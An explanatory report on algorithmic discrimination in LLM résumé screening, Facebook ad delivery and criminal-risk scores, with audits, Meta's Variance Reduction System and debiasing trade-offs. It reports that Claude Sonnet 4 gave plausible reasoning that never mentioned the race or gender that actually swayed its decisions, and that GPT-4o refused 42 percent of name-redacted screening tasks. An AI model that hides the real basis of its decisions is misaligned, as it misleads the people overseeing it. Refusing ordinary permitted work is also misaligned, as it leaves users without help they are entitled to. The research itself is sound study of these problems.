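The simplest remedy is to add an instruction not to discriminate to the prompt, the text that tells a model what to do. This worked well in early tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed that four different warnings against discrimination nearly eliminated racial and gender gaps when the prompt contained little beyond the candidate's details.

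They then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and text about its culture from its public careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Although the warnings stayed in place, interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. When the prompt included details about Meta, the racial gap in Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11.

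Small changes had effects that would be hard to predict. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with the Meta text when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and came back when the researchers added the 10 percent limit. Removing every phrase about diversity from the Meta text made little difference, so the models were not simply following the company's stated values.

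Reading a model's explanation did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's race or gender changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender, and contained only plausible comments about experience and skills.

Gerszberg and colleagues also found that neither asking for fairness nor asking for reasons reduced bias consistently, and that asking for reasons made models 15 to 40 percent less likely to hire anyone. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues gave 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models scored women 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. Telling them in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender made no meaningful difference.

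Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap in the Japanese experiment, but GPT-4o refused to answer 42 percent of the time when a privacy filter replaced the name with a placeholder. Removing names may also work less well on résumés with other clues. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college such as Morehouse or a mostly white university such as Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges.

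### Removing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's internal numbers. At each layer, they calculated the average list of numbers for texts about white people and for texts about Black people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model represents race. They then moved every new text to the midpoint b between the two groups in that direction:

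v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of numbers and v·u is its position along the direction u. If texts about white people average 4 along u and texts about Black people average 2, the midpoint is 3. A résumé at 3.8 moves down by 0.8 and one at 2.1 moves up by 0.9, so both end at 3 and the model can no longer use that direction to distinguish them. The researchers did the same for gender.

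This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. It also worked for the college memberships, although the researchers had found the directions using texts that signalled race in other ways. Most of the models lost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three models and by 3.7 points in the fourth.

The method is more reliable than a warning in the prompt, but an employer can use it only with access to the model's internal numbers. Karvonen and Marks tested it on four open models, and a company that rents a closed model would have to rely on the developer to apply it. They tested only for bias between Black and white candidates and between men and women. The method does nothing about disability bias unless someone finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that represents disability. Anyone who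 sees the preference for Black applicants as a fair correction would regard removing it as a loss.

### Do people correct biased advice?

Many employers have a person make the final decision, which reduces bias only if that person notices and resists a biased recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates were equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose more people from one group than the other.

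The AI advice was simulated, so the researchers could control how biased it was. They based the moderate levels of bias on tests of real embedding models. These are the results for well-paid jobs such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner:

| AI advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
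| Extreme bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People followed moderately biased advice almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted extreme bias only slightly. Even those who rated the advice as poor often followed it. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand seemed to make people choose about 13 percent more candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes, but the comparisons behind that figure were not statistically significant on their own.

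Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary on the experiment, argues that rules requiring human involvement therefore fall short. The experiment supports this when candidates are closely matched. But its four main candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the advice and could use it to break a tie. A recruiter might resist advice to pass over a clearly better candidate. The participants were also not choosing their own colleagues, and all the candidates were men.

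Evidence from other settings is more mixed. Allegheny County's child-protection screeners caught many faulty scores, but they could hear the caller's account. A recruiter who sees only the top of a ranked list cannot find the applicants a model wrongly placed at the bottom.

### From simulated audits to real hiring

These audits measure how a model responds to prompts written by researchers. A commercial product may add a detailed job description, a scoring guide or a filter that removes names, and Karvonen and Marks showed that far smaller changes can create or remove a gap. A result for GPT-4o therefore does not necessarily apply to every product that uses it. To check for a gap, employers would have to run paired tests on the system they use, with their own prompts and job ads.

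Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the experiment on biased advice, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that "getting access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible". Without such data, nobody can tell how many applicants are affected by the gaps that audits find between groups, or whether an advantage at the first screening survives the interview. The audits also can't show whether the people a model prefers would do the job better, because they use invented candidates or anonymous résumés.

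The way an audit signals identity also matters. Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race, gender and disability on the résumé, which may draw more attention to them than a name would. Employers often collect such information on a separate form that a screener never sees. Stating it on the résumé is a particular problem for the disability result, since many applicants do not mention a disability.

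The results also date quickly. The newest models Wang and colleagues tested include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, while the newest Gao and colleagues tested came out in April 2026, and several of the models in Gao and colleagues' study are small, cheap versions. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the most recent, had no clear gap by race or gender, which may mean that developers are getting closer to equal treatment. But Gao and colleagues gave it short prompts without any text about the company's culture, and Karvonen and Marks found that models can look fairer than they are under those conditions.

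## Why do job and housing ads reach different groups when the advertiser targets everyone?

A platform's software chooses who in the advertiser's audience sees an ad, favoring people who seem likely to respond and are cheap to reach. Both criteria can skew delivery by race or gender even when the advertiser targets everyone. In one set of experiments, Facebook delivered timber-industry job ads to an audience that was 90 percent male and supermarket cashier ads to one that was 85 percent female, although the advertiser had requested the same audience for both.

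### Targeting came first

The first complaints were about targeting, which advertisers control. In 2016, ProPublica reporters bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". A year later, ProPublica reported that dozens of companies were hiding job ads from older workers. Facebook banned some of these options. Later, to settle several lawsuits, it stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, *Discrimination through optimization*, 2019).

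These changes did not address ad delivery, which the platform controls. They may have made delivery more important, because an advertiser who can't narrow an audience leaves more of the choice of who sees the ad to the platform.

### How the auction works

Whenever there is room to show a user an ad, Meta, which owns Facebook, runs an auction among the ads whose audiences include that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

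total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score rates the ad's text and images. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta's software then chooses a bid for each user, which the advertiser doesn't see.

Suppose an employer's ad has a bid of $10 and a quality score of zero. The ad can lose women in two ways:

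| | Estimated action rate | Job ad's total value | Best rival ad | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different interest: men | 2% | 0.20 | 0.15 | Job ad |
| Different interest: women | 1% | 0.10 | 0.15 | Rival |
| Different price: men | 2% | 0.20 | 0.15 | Job ad |
| Different price: women | 2% | 0.20 | 0.25 | Rival |

In the first pair of rows, the software predicts that women will respond half as often as men, but women never see the ad at all. In practice, an ad's rivals vary from user to user, so the split is rarely this complete.

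In the second pair, the software predicts that men and women will respond equally often, but another advertiser, perhaps a shop, is willing to pay more to reach women. The employer could reach both groups by raising its bid to $13, but it would first have to know that its ad wasn't reaching women.

### When women cost more to reach

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an ad in 191 countries offering "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and maths). They asked Facebook to show it to men and women over 18 and set the same maximum bid for both. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. Among people aged 25 to 54, men saw it 38 percent more often than women.

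Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men (0.167 percent against 0.131 percent), and women are at least as active on Facebook as men. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore looked at the price of reaching each sex. Facebook's suggested bids were higher for women on average, especially at the ages where the ad reached far fewer women than men. This may be because women are more likely to buy something after clicking on an ad, as they were in one online retailer's data. The careers website paid the same 12 cents per click for both sexes, which fits the price explanation, because an ad with a fixed maximum bid loses the more expensive auctions.

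This evidence is indirect because the researchers could not see rival bids. The click rates also don't show that women in general were more interested in the ad. If rivals bid more for women, the ad reaches only the women the software rates as most likely to click, so those who see it will click more than average.

Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the software might have learned local prejudices, and found no link between the gap and women's education or employment in each country. That test is weak because more than half of the countries had no data on each measure, and the researchers counted those countries as if they had scored low.

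Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation more directly by running identical ads on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55 percent male at the lowest budgets and under 45 percent male at the highest. An employer with a small budget may therefore reach fewer women without knowing it.

Laws against discriminatory targeting can stop advertisers from correcting the imbalance. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women so that they could pay to reach equal numbers of each. Facebook rejected the ad because federal law forbids aiming a job ad at one gender. They also found the same male skew on three advertising platforms besides Facebook.

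### When the software predicts who will be interested

*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013), an early audit of Google's ads, found a large racial difference but could not explain it. Sweeney searched for 2,184 people's names on two websites that carried the ads. In some of the ads, a company selling public records asked whether the person had been arrested. For first names given mainly to Black babies, such as DeShawn and Jermaine, these arrest ads appeared in 81 to 86 percent of searches on one site and 92 to 95 percent on the other. For names given mainly to white babies, such as Jill and Emma, the figures were 23 to 29 percent and 0 to 60 percent. The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name.

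The advertiser said it had given Google the same wording for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. If people clicked on "Arrested?" more often when it followed a Black name, an auction that favors ads that get more clicks could have produced the pattern by itself. But Sweeney could not tell whether the advertiser, Google or the public was responsible.

Ali and colleagues narrowed down the cause by running several Facebook ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget. Rival advertisers and the mix of people online then affect every ad equally, so any difference in who sees the ads must come from how the platform treats them. A bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75 percent male, and a cosmetics ad's was over 90 percent female. Most of the difference came from the picture. When the researchers swapped the ads' pictures partway through, the audiences reversed within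 an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not noticeably changed.

The researchers then made pictures so transparent that people saw only a white square, though a computer could still read the image. Among users across the United States, ads with hidden, stereotypically masculine pictures reached an audience that was nearly 60 percent men, compared with about 45 percent for stereotypically feminine ones. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was evidently recognising the images and predicting who would like them.

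Such a prediction may be accurate, and missing a cosmetics ad does little harm. But a woman who would have applied for a job never learns of the vacancy if the software chooses which ads to show her based on what other women click on.

### How auditors measure race

Facebook tells advertisers the gender of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. Ali and colleagues worked around this with North Carolina's public voter records, which list both race and address. They uploaded a list of only white voters from one set of regions and only Black voters from another. If Facebook then reports that 100 people saw an ad in the first set and 300 in the second, the audience was 75 percent Black. Auditors can run the ad again with the regions reversed to make sure they are not mistaking a regional difference for a racial one. About a tenth of the ads reached people outside the listed regions, whose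 race the researchers could not infer.

The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each, and linked every ad to real vacancies. These are some of the results:

| Job advertised | Audience by gender | Audience by race |
|---|---|---|
| Timber industry | Over 90% men | Over 70% white |
| Janitor | Over 65% women | Over 75% Black |
| Supermarket cashier (most extreme result) | 85% women | |
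| Taxi driver (most extreme result) | | 75% Black |

The gender figures are more reliable than the racial ones because they come directly from Facebook. For the job ads, the researchers did not reverse the regions, so part of the racial difference could reflect where people live. Timber jobs, for example, might appeal more to people in one part of the state.

The researchers did reverse the regions for housing ads. About 73 percent of the people who saw an ad for luxury rentals were Black, compared with 51 percent for an ad for cheap houses for sale. An unrelated ad that linked to Google had a similar audience to the luxury rental ad, so the unusual result was the ad for cheap houses, which reached a much whiter audience than an ordinary ad would have. The researchers can't tell which feature of the ad caused this, or whether housing ads in general follow the same pattern.

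When the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019, the company replied that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system created discrimination. In another case it had argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". These experiments are strong evidence against both claims. They were run before Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, which led the company to correct how it delivered housing ads and, later, job and credit ads.

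### Could qualifications explain the difference?

A platform could reply that it shows timber jobs to men because more men have the relevant experience, and American law lets employers take genuine job requirements into account. To test this, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, compared jobs that needed similar qualifications at companies with very different workforces:

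| Job | Company with more men | Company with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% men) | Instacart (over 50% women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% women among all staff) | Netflix (35% women in technical jobs) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (car dealers: 18% women) | Reeds Jewelers (jewellery shops: 62% women) |

The sales figures are for the two industries, not the companies. If delivery depended only on qualifications, both ads in a pair should reach the same mix of men and women. On Facebook, the mix differed in all nine trials, and the differences followed the gender split in the existing workforces. For instance, the Domino's ad reached a higher proportion of men than the Instacart ad.

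The researchers had asked Facebook to find people likely to apply, so Facebook could have blamed the gaps on that request. They therefore repeated the test, this time asking Facebook to reach as many people as possible. The gaps shrank but were still statistically significant in seven of the nine trials.

LinkedIn showed a statistically significant gap in only one of nine trials, and that gap was barely significant. This is encouraging, but less certain than the Facebook result. LinkedIn does not report gender, so the researchers inferred it from users' counties. In the runs with published breakdowns, LinkedIn hid the county for 31 to 44 percent of views, which left only about 300 to 500 views per ad. With so few views, a single run would miss a gap of 6 or 7 percentage points about half the time.

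In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied the same idea to race by pairing ads for for-profit and public colleges that offer online degrees and are not very selective. One pair was Strayer University, a for-profit college where 79 percent of students are Black, and Colorado State University, a public one where 7 percent are. They measured skew as the Black share of people who saw the for-profit college's ad minus the Black share of people who saw the public college's ad. If both audiences are 60 percent Black, the skew is zero, because whatever produced that share affected both ads equally.

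When the ads showed a logo or campus, every ad for a for-profit college reached a larger share of Black users than the matching ad for a public college, and the difference was statistically significant in five of six tests. For the pair that included Strayer, the difference was 7 percentage points in one test and 11 points in another that used student photographs from the colleges' real ads. The software may have learned the pattern from earlier users, since for-profit colleges have long aimed their advertising at minorities.

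Seeing more ads for for-profit colleges is not necessarily an advantage, because their students default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. The audit also covered three private universities whose marketing or enrolment had attracted legal scrutiny. For one of them, DeVry University, the ad's audience was 52 percent Black, compared with 44 percent for the matching public university's ad. Meta's correction system does not cover education ads, so this kind of skew could continue even if the system works perfectly.

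These paired designs rule out differences in qualifications better than differences in interests. Black users may be more familiar with Strayer, and women may be more interested in delivering groceries than pizza. Even if the ad system predicted such interests accurately, people with the same qualifications would still get unequal access to an opportunity.

Newspapers also reach some groups more than others, but an employer can buy space in one with mixed readers, and a reader who wants other job ads can pick up another paper. Ali and colleagues point out that when Facebook's software predicts that a user won't be interested in timber work, the user has no comparable way to find the ads it leaves out.

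### European rulings on job ads

The campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook job ads in the Netherlands and five other countries. It reports that in Britain, men made up 96 percent of the people who saw an ad for mechanics and 75 percent of those who saw one for pilots. Women made up 95 percent of those who saw an ad for nursery nurses and 77 percent for psychologists. Differences in who was online cannot explain gaps this large, but the tests did not separate interest from qualifications, as the paired American tests did.

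On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch users. According to Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, the Institute found that the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by mainly showing "typically female professions" to women. The complainants' lawyers set out the reasoning in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The Institute held that showing job ads is a service covered by equal-treatment law, and that Global Witness's tests were enough to presume discrimination. Meta then had to disprove it and failed to. The Institute also said Meta has a duty to check its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract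 it.

France's rights watchdog, the Defender of Rights, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it would do. Meta replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

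Real Women in Trucking has filed a charge against Meta with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Its lawyers, Gupta Wessler, say Meta's own data on employers' ads show the algorithm steering job ads away from people because of their gender or age. If so, the problem affects employers' real ads as well as test ads.

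## Did Meta's correction of its ad delivery give more people access?

Meta's correction, called the Variance Reduction System, probably did not give more people access. It brought the racial mix of people who saw test ads much closer to that of the advertiser's chosen audience, but the ads reached about 10 percent fewer people for the same money. Meta built the system for US housing ads under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department. Under an earlier settlement, it had tried a simpler fix, removing protected traits from one of its tools, which changed very little.

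### Removing protected traits

Facebook let advertisers upload a list of people, such as existing customers, and built a much larger "lookalike" audience of similar users. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in 2018 because landlords could use Facebook's targeting tools to exclude protected groups. In the March 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to change the lookalike tool for housing, job and credit ads. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, selected similar users without using age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school, interests or postcode.

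Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave the lookalike and Special Ad audience tools the same lists of voters. When a list contained only men, men made up over 99 percent of the people who saw an ad aimed at the lookalike audience and over 95 percent of those who saw one aimed at the Special Ad audience.

The researchers compared the tools by race by checking how many of a separate group of North Carolina voters each audience included. Starting from a list of Black voters, Facebook built a Special Ad audience that included 62 percent of the Black voters in this group and 12 percent of the white voters. The lookalike audience included 61 percent of the Black voters and 16 percent of the white voters, so removing the traits did not reduce the racial gap. Most people in these audiences were not in the voter records, and their race is unknown.

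The researchers also acted as an employer looking for people like its current staff, using Facebook's employees as the source list. The resulting job ad reached an audience that was 88 percent male, compared with 54 percent when the source list was random Americans. Facebook reported that 63 percent of its staff were men.

The tool's results could still reflect the missing traits through Facebook's other data about its users, much as a race-blind bail score reflects race through criminal records. Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement, since it had removed the inputs it agreed to remove. In June 2022, Meta announced that it would retire the tool for housing ads, and it chose to do the same for job and credit ads (Cormican, 2022, *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*).

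### How the new system works

The Department of Justice sued Meta that same month, alleging both disparate treatment and disparate impact in housing ads. The two sides settled immediately. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a $115,054 penalty, the highest the law allowed. This time Meta had to measure who saw each housing ad and correct the result.

Meta's engineers describe the method in a paper by Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. It has five steps:

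1. Meta identifies the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on its platforms in the past 30 days. It then works out each group's share of all the ads these people saw, called the eligible ratio. Heavy users see more ads, so they count for more.
2. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode, using census statistics.
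3. Once the ad has been running for a while, Meta calculates each group's share of the ad's impressions, meaning the times it has appeared on someone's screen. This is the delivery ratio. Meta adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.
4. Meta compares the two ratios to get the ad's "variance", which is different from the statistical term.
5. Software raises or lowers the ad's bid for each user to bring the ratios closer together.

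The formula for step 4 is:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible ratio is 50 percent men and 50 percent women, but 40 percent of a housing ad's impressions go to men and 60 percent to women:

½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

Meta would have to move a tenth of the ad's impressions from women to men to match the ratio in the eligible audience. It calculates variance for race in the same way, using four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other.

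The software that adjusts bids receives a numerical summary of the user's activity and a list of the groups the ad is under-serving, but not the user's gender or race. In training, it is rewarded when its higher bids get the ad to more people from those groups, so it learns which kinds of activity tend to go with which group. The correction therefore relies on proxies, which are also the reason Special Ad Audiences failed.

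Raising the bid lifts a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40 percent of the time, while lowering it would push the ad to the bottom about 85 percent of the time. Timmaraju and colleagues tested two versions of the correction on live ads for two weeks. The version that only raised bids cut the share of ads with a variance above 10 percent by 54 percent for gender and 30 percent for race. The version that also lowered bids cut it by 76 percent for gender and 54 percent for race. Lowering bids evened out the audience by making the ad less likely to reach some users.

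The settlement set targets for "coverage", the share of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit:

| Size of ad | Gender, within 5% | Gender, within 10% | Race, within 5% | Race, within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | 78.3% | 90.2% | 56.8% | 80.1% |
| At least 1,000 impressions | 84.5% | 91.7% | 61.0% | 81.0% |

### Testing the correction with 36 pairs of ads

In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues ran the same ad twice, each time for a day with a budget of $20. They labelled one copy as a housing ad, which switches the correction on. Meta may reject a real housing ad that lacks the label, so they used six non-housing ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They tested each ad for race and gender with three different audiences, which made 36 pairs of ads.

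The correction did what the settlement required. It reduced the variance for race from above 10 percent in all 18 tests to below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. Gender needed little correction, because the variance was already below 5 percent in 15 of the 18 tests.

Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the corrected ads. That makes the corrected ads look close to the target almost by definition. But they also checked how many people in each group Meta had matched to real accounts. That split was 43 percent Black, close to the estimate of 42 percent, so the result is probably sound.

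The correction also reduced mean reach, the average number of different people who saw an ad, by 9.82 percent and raised the cost per person reached by 12.02 percent. The rise in cost mostly follows from the fall in reach, because reaching 10 percent fewer people on a fixed budget makes each one about 11 percent more expensive.

A fall in total reach doesn't necessarily mean that nobody gained. This invented ad has an eligible audience that is half men and half women, and everyone it reaches sees it once:

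| | Women reached | Men reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Correction with the same reach | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Correction with 10% less reach | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Levelling down | 400 | 400 | 800 |

All three corrections reduce the variance to zero. When reach falls by 10 percent, 50 more men see the ad than before. In the last row, 200 fewer women see the ad and no more men do, which is known as levelling down.

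To tell these cases apart, Imana and colleagues looked at each group's reach for the hair-product ad, which, without the correction, they expected to go mainly to Black users and women. In all three gender tests and one of the three race tests, both groups saw the ad less when the correction was on. In another race test, one group lost a lot of reach without a corresponding gain for the other.

This is good evidence that levelling down can happen, but six pairs for one product can't show how often it happens to housing ads. The wider study was also small, and campaigns with larger budgets might lose more or less reach. The two copies of each ad went to different people so that they would not bid against each other, which means they may have faced different rivals. The housing label might also affect delivery in some way besides switching on the correction.

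### What the settlement's targets leave out

Meta can meet the targets without giving more people access, because the targets count impressions rather than people. In an example from Imana and colleagues, an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Half of its impressions go to women, so its variance would be zero if the eligible ratio were 50:50. The settlement also does not prohibit reducing an ad's total impressions, so Meta can comply by levelling down.

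The targets also count every ad with enough impressions equally, whether it appears a thousand times or a million. They allow up to 19 percent of ads with at least 1,000 impressions to exceed the 10 percent limit for race. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using 32,867 political ads, for which Meta publishes data on spending and audience size. If Meta corrected all but the largest 19 percent of those ads, 79 percent of impressions would go uncorrected, compared with about 19 percent if it chose the uncorrected ads at random.

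Meta's software may do worse with small campaigns than with large ones. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) lists low-volume ads as a difficulty because they give the system fewer chances to find a correction that works. The slightly lower targets for ads with fewer impressions fit that explanation. There is no evidence that Meta leaves out large campaigns. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for small and large campaigns, which would settle the question.

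Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that Meta's system does not cover disability, national origin or combinations of traits. For example, an ad that reached only Black men and white women, in equal numbers, could have a variance of zero for both race and gender, although no Black women or white men saw it.

Meta says it has done what it agreed to do and more. In the post *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, reports that an outside reviewer twice confirmed that the system met its targets. Austin also says that Meta could not wait for the industry to agree on how to make ads fair.

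The reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, worked from totals that Meta supplied. It ran no test ads and received no cost information, so it could not have noticed the loss of reach. Imana and colleagues' results support Meta's claim that variance fell, but the researchers disagree with the company about whether lower variance is enough.

### Job and credit ads

Meta extended the system to US job and credit ads in October 2023. The settlement did not require this, and its targets do not apply to those ads. Imana and colleagues tested the extension by running the hair-product ad under different labels:

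| Label on the ad | Share of impressions going to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The estimated eligible ratio was 42 percent, so the variance remained above 10 percent under the job and credit labels. This is the study's most troubling result for job seekers, because the best evidence of skewed delivery comes from job ads. The result is based on one product and three audiences, but the difference between the labels was consistent. Meta may have set looser limits for job and credit ads. Imana and colleagues urge Meta to publish the targets it uses.

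### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler correction. They split a $20 budget into four campaigns of $5 each, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined results with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's correction, again in 36 tests.

In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. A fairer audience therefore doesn't require the loss of reach seen under Meta's system. Part of the reason may be that each small campaign can find the users who are cheapest to reach within its own group, while Meta's system changes bids by a fixed multiple.

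Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, because some groups cost more to reach. The researchers compared the split campaigns only with Meta's correction, so their result doesn't show that splitting reaches more people than leaving an ad uncorrected. They present splitting as a starting point rather than a finished solution.

Advertisers could not easily split their ad budgets by race or gender themselves. They rarely know the race of the people they target, and Meta does not let them choose a gender for housing or job ads. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget for them, using the race estimates it already makes. But Meta would then have to sort individual users by estimated race. Its current system avoids doing this, and it could lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

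### Is the correction still running?

The settlement put Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Neither side appears to have announced an extension, so the oversight has probably ended. The department's web page about the case lists no reviewer's report after October 2024, apart from an update that December.

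Meta's limits on targeting were still in place shortly before the oversight was due to end. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, bars advertisers of housing, jobs and financial products from targeting people by gender or postcode and from using lookalike audiences. It does not mention the Variance Reduction System. Meta does not seem to have announced withdrawing the system, but it has not clearly confirmed that it still uses it. Outside researchers could find out by repeating the paired tests.

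## Which ways of removing bias backfire, and which work?

Hiding a protected trait from a model can harm the group it is meant to protect, and so can forcing the model to give two groups equal error rates or approval rates. Three other remedies have better support: predicting an outcome closer to the decision's real aim, finding out what happens to people whose outcomes aren't recorded, and choosing the fairest of several equally accurate models.

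| What the remedy changes | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Leave out sex or race | Scores become less accurate for one group |
| Target outcome | Predict illness instead of medical spending | The better outcome may be rare or expensive to measure |
| Training | Require equal error rates | Some people get a decision that helps nobody |
| Threshold | Set a different cut-off for each group | The rule treats equally risky people differently |
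| Choice of model | Pick the version with the smallest gap | The small gap may be luck |

A change to training can also have effects that nobody intended. Post-training, for example, increased language models' penalty for disabled job applicants.

### Hiding sex or race from a model

Suppose 1,000 people have the same criminal record, and 800 of them are men. Later, 45 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women have a new arrest. A model that doesn't know anyone's sex gives them all the same score:

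0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 30 = 42 percent

A court with a threshold of 40 percent would detain all 1,000. If the model used each person's sex, the court would release the 200 women, 140 of whom would have no new arrest. With a threshold of 43 percent, hiding sex would help the men, because the court would release everyone.

COMPAS scores overstate women's risk relative to men's. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 55 percent of women with a score of seven in Broward County reoffended, compared with 65 percent of men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, and the difference was similar across the scale. A judge who applies one cut-off to everyone is therefore stricter with women than with men of the same risk. The paper's original version (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) notes that Wisconsin uses separate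 tools for men and women. The state's Supreme Court accepted this in 2016 because it makes the scores more accurate, but did not rule on whether it violates equal protection.

Including race in a bail score could make the score less fair. Han and colleagues found that Black defendants whom COMPAS labelled low-risk had more new arrests than white defendants with the same label. Adding race to COMPAS would probably raise those Black defendants' scores. If the extra arrests came from heavier policing, the new scores would predict arrests better but treat Black defendants less fairly.

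Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a developer should build the most accurate model possible, using race if it helps. They say an institution that wants more equal results should then change how it uses the predictions, for example by setting different thresholds. In their college admissions example, including race in the model could make admissions both more equal and more efficient.

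This can happen, for example, if advanced courses predict success for white applicants but are weak predictors for Black applicants, whose schools often don't offer them. A race-blind model gives everyone the same credit for these courses. If a college plans to admit 50 Black students, a model that uses race can better identify the 50 most likely to succeed. But a college that adopted the model without adjusting its admission threshold might admit fewer Black students. The Supreme Court has since barred American colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

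In later work, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that regulators should make companies disclose their algorithms but not restrict how they train them. In their theoretical model, algorithms under this rule always discriminate less than people deciding alone. That conclusion depends on disclosure, but suppliers such as the maker of COMPAS keep their formulas secret.

If a court must apply one threshold to everyone, any correction for bias has to be made to the score itself. Arnold and colleagues subtract from each input only the racial difference between equally risky defendants, while a more common method subtracts the whole racial difference. If Black defendants are 15 percentage points more likely to have a prior conviction, but the gap between equally risky defendants is only 10 points, subtracting all 15 would overcorrect by 5 points.

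### Equalising error rates or approval rates

Legislators in Idaho once proposed requiring pretrial tools to have equal error rates across groups, but the bill did not pass. Such a rule conflicts with other standards of fairness, as the impossibility results show, and it can also lead to worse decisions.

Suppose a court wants to detain someone only if the crime this prevents outweighs the harm of jail. It should then use this threshold:

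risk ≥ cost of detaining one person ÷ value of preventing one crime

If society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, the threshold for detention is a 25 percent risk of violent crime. In Broward County, 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants were arrested again for violence, so a larger share of Black defendants would be above that threshold, even among those who would not be arrested again for violence.

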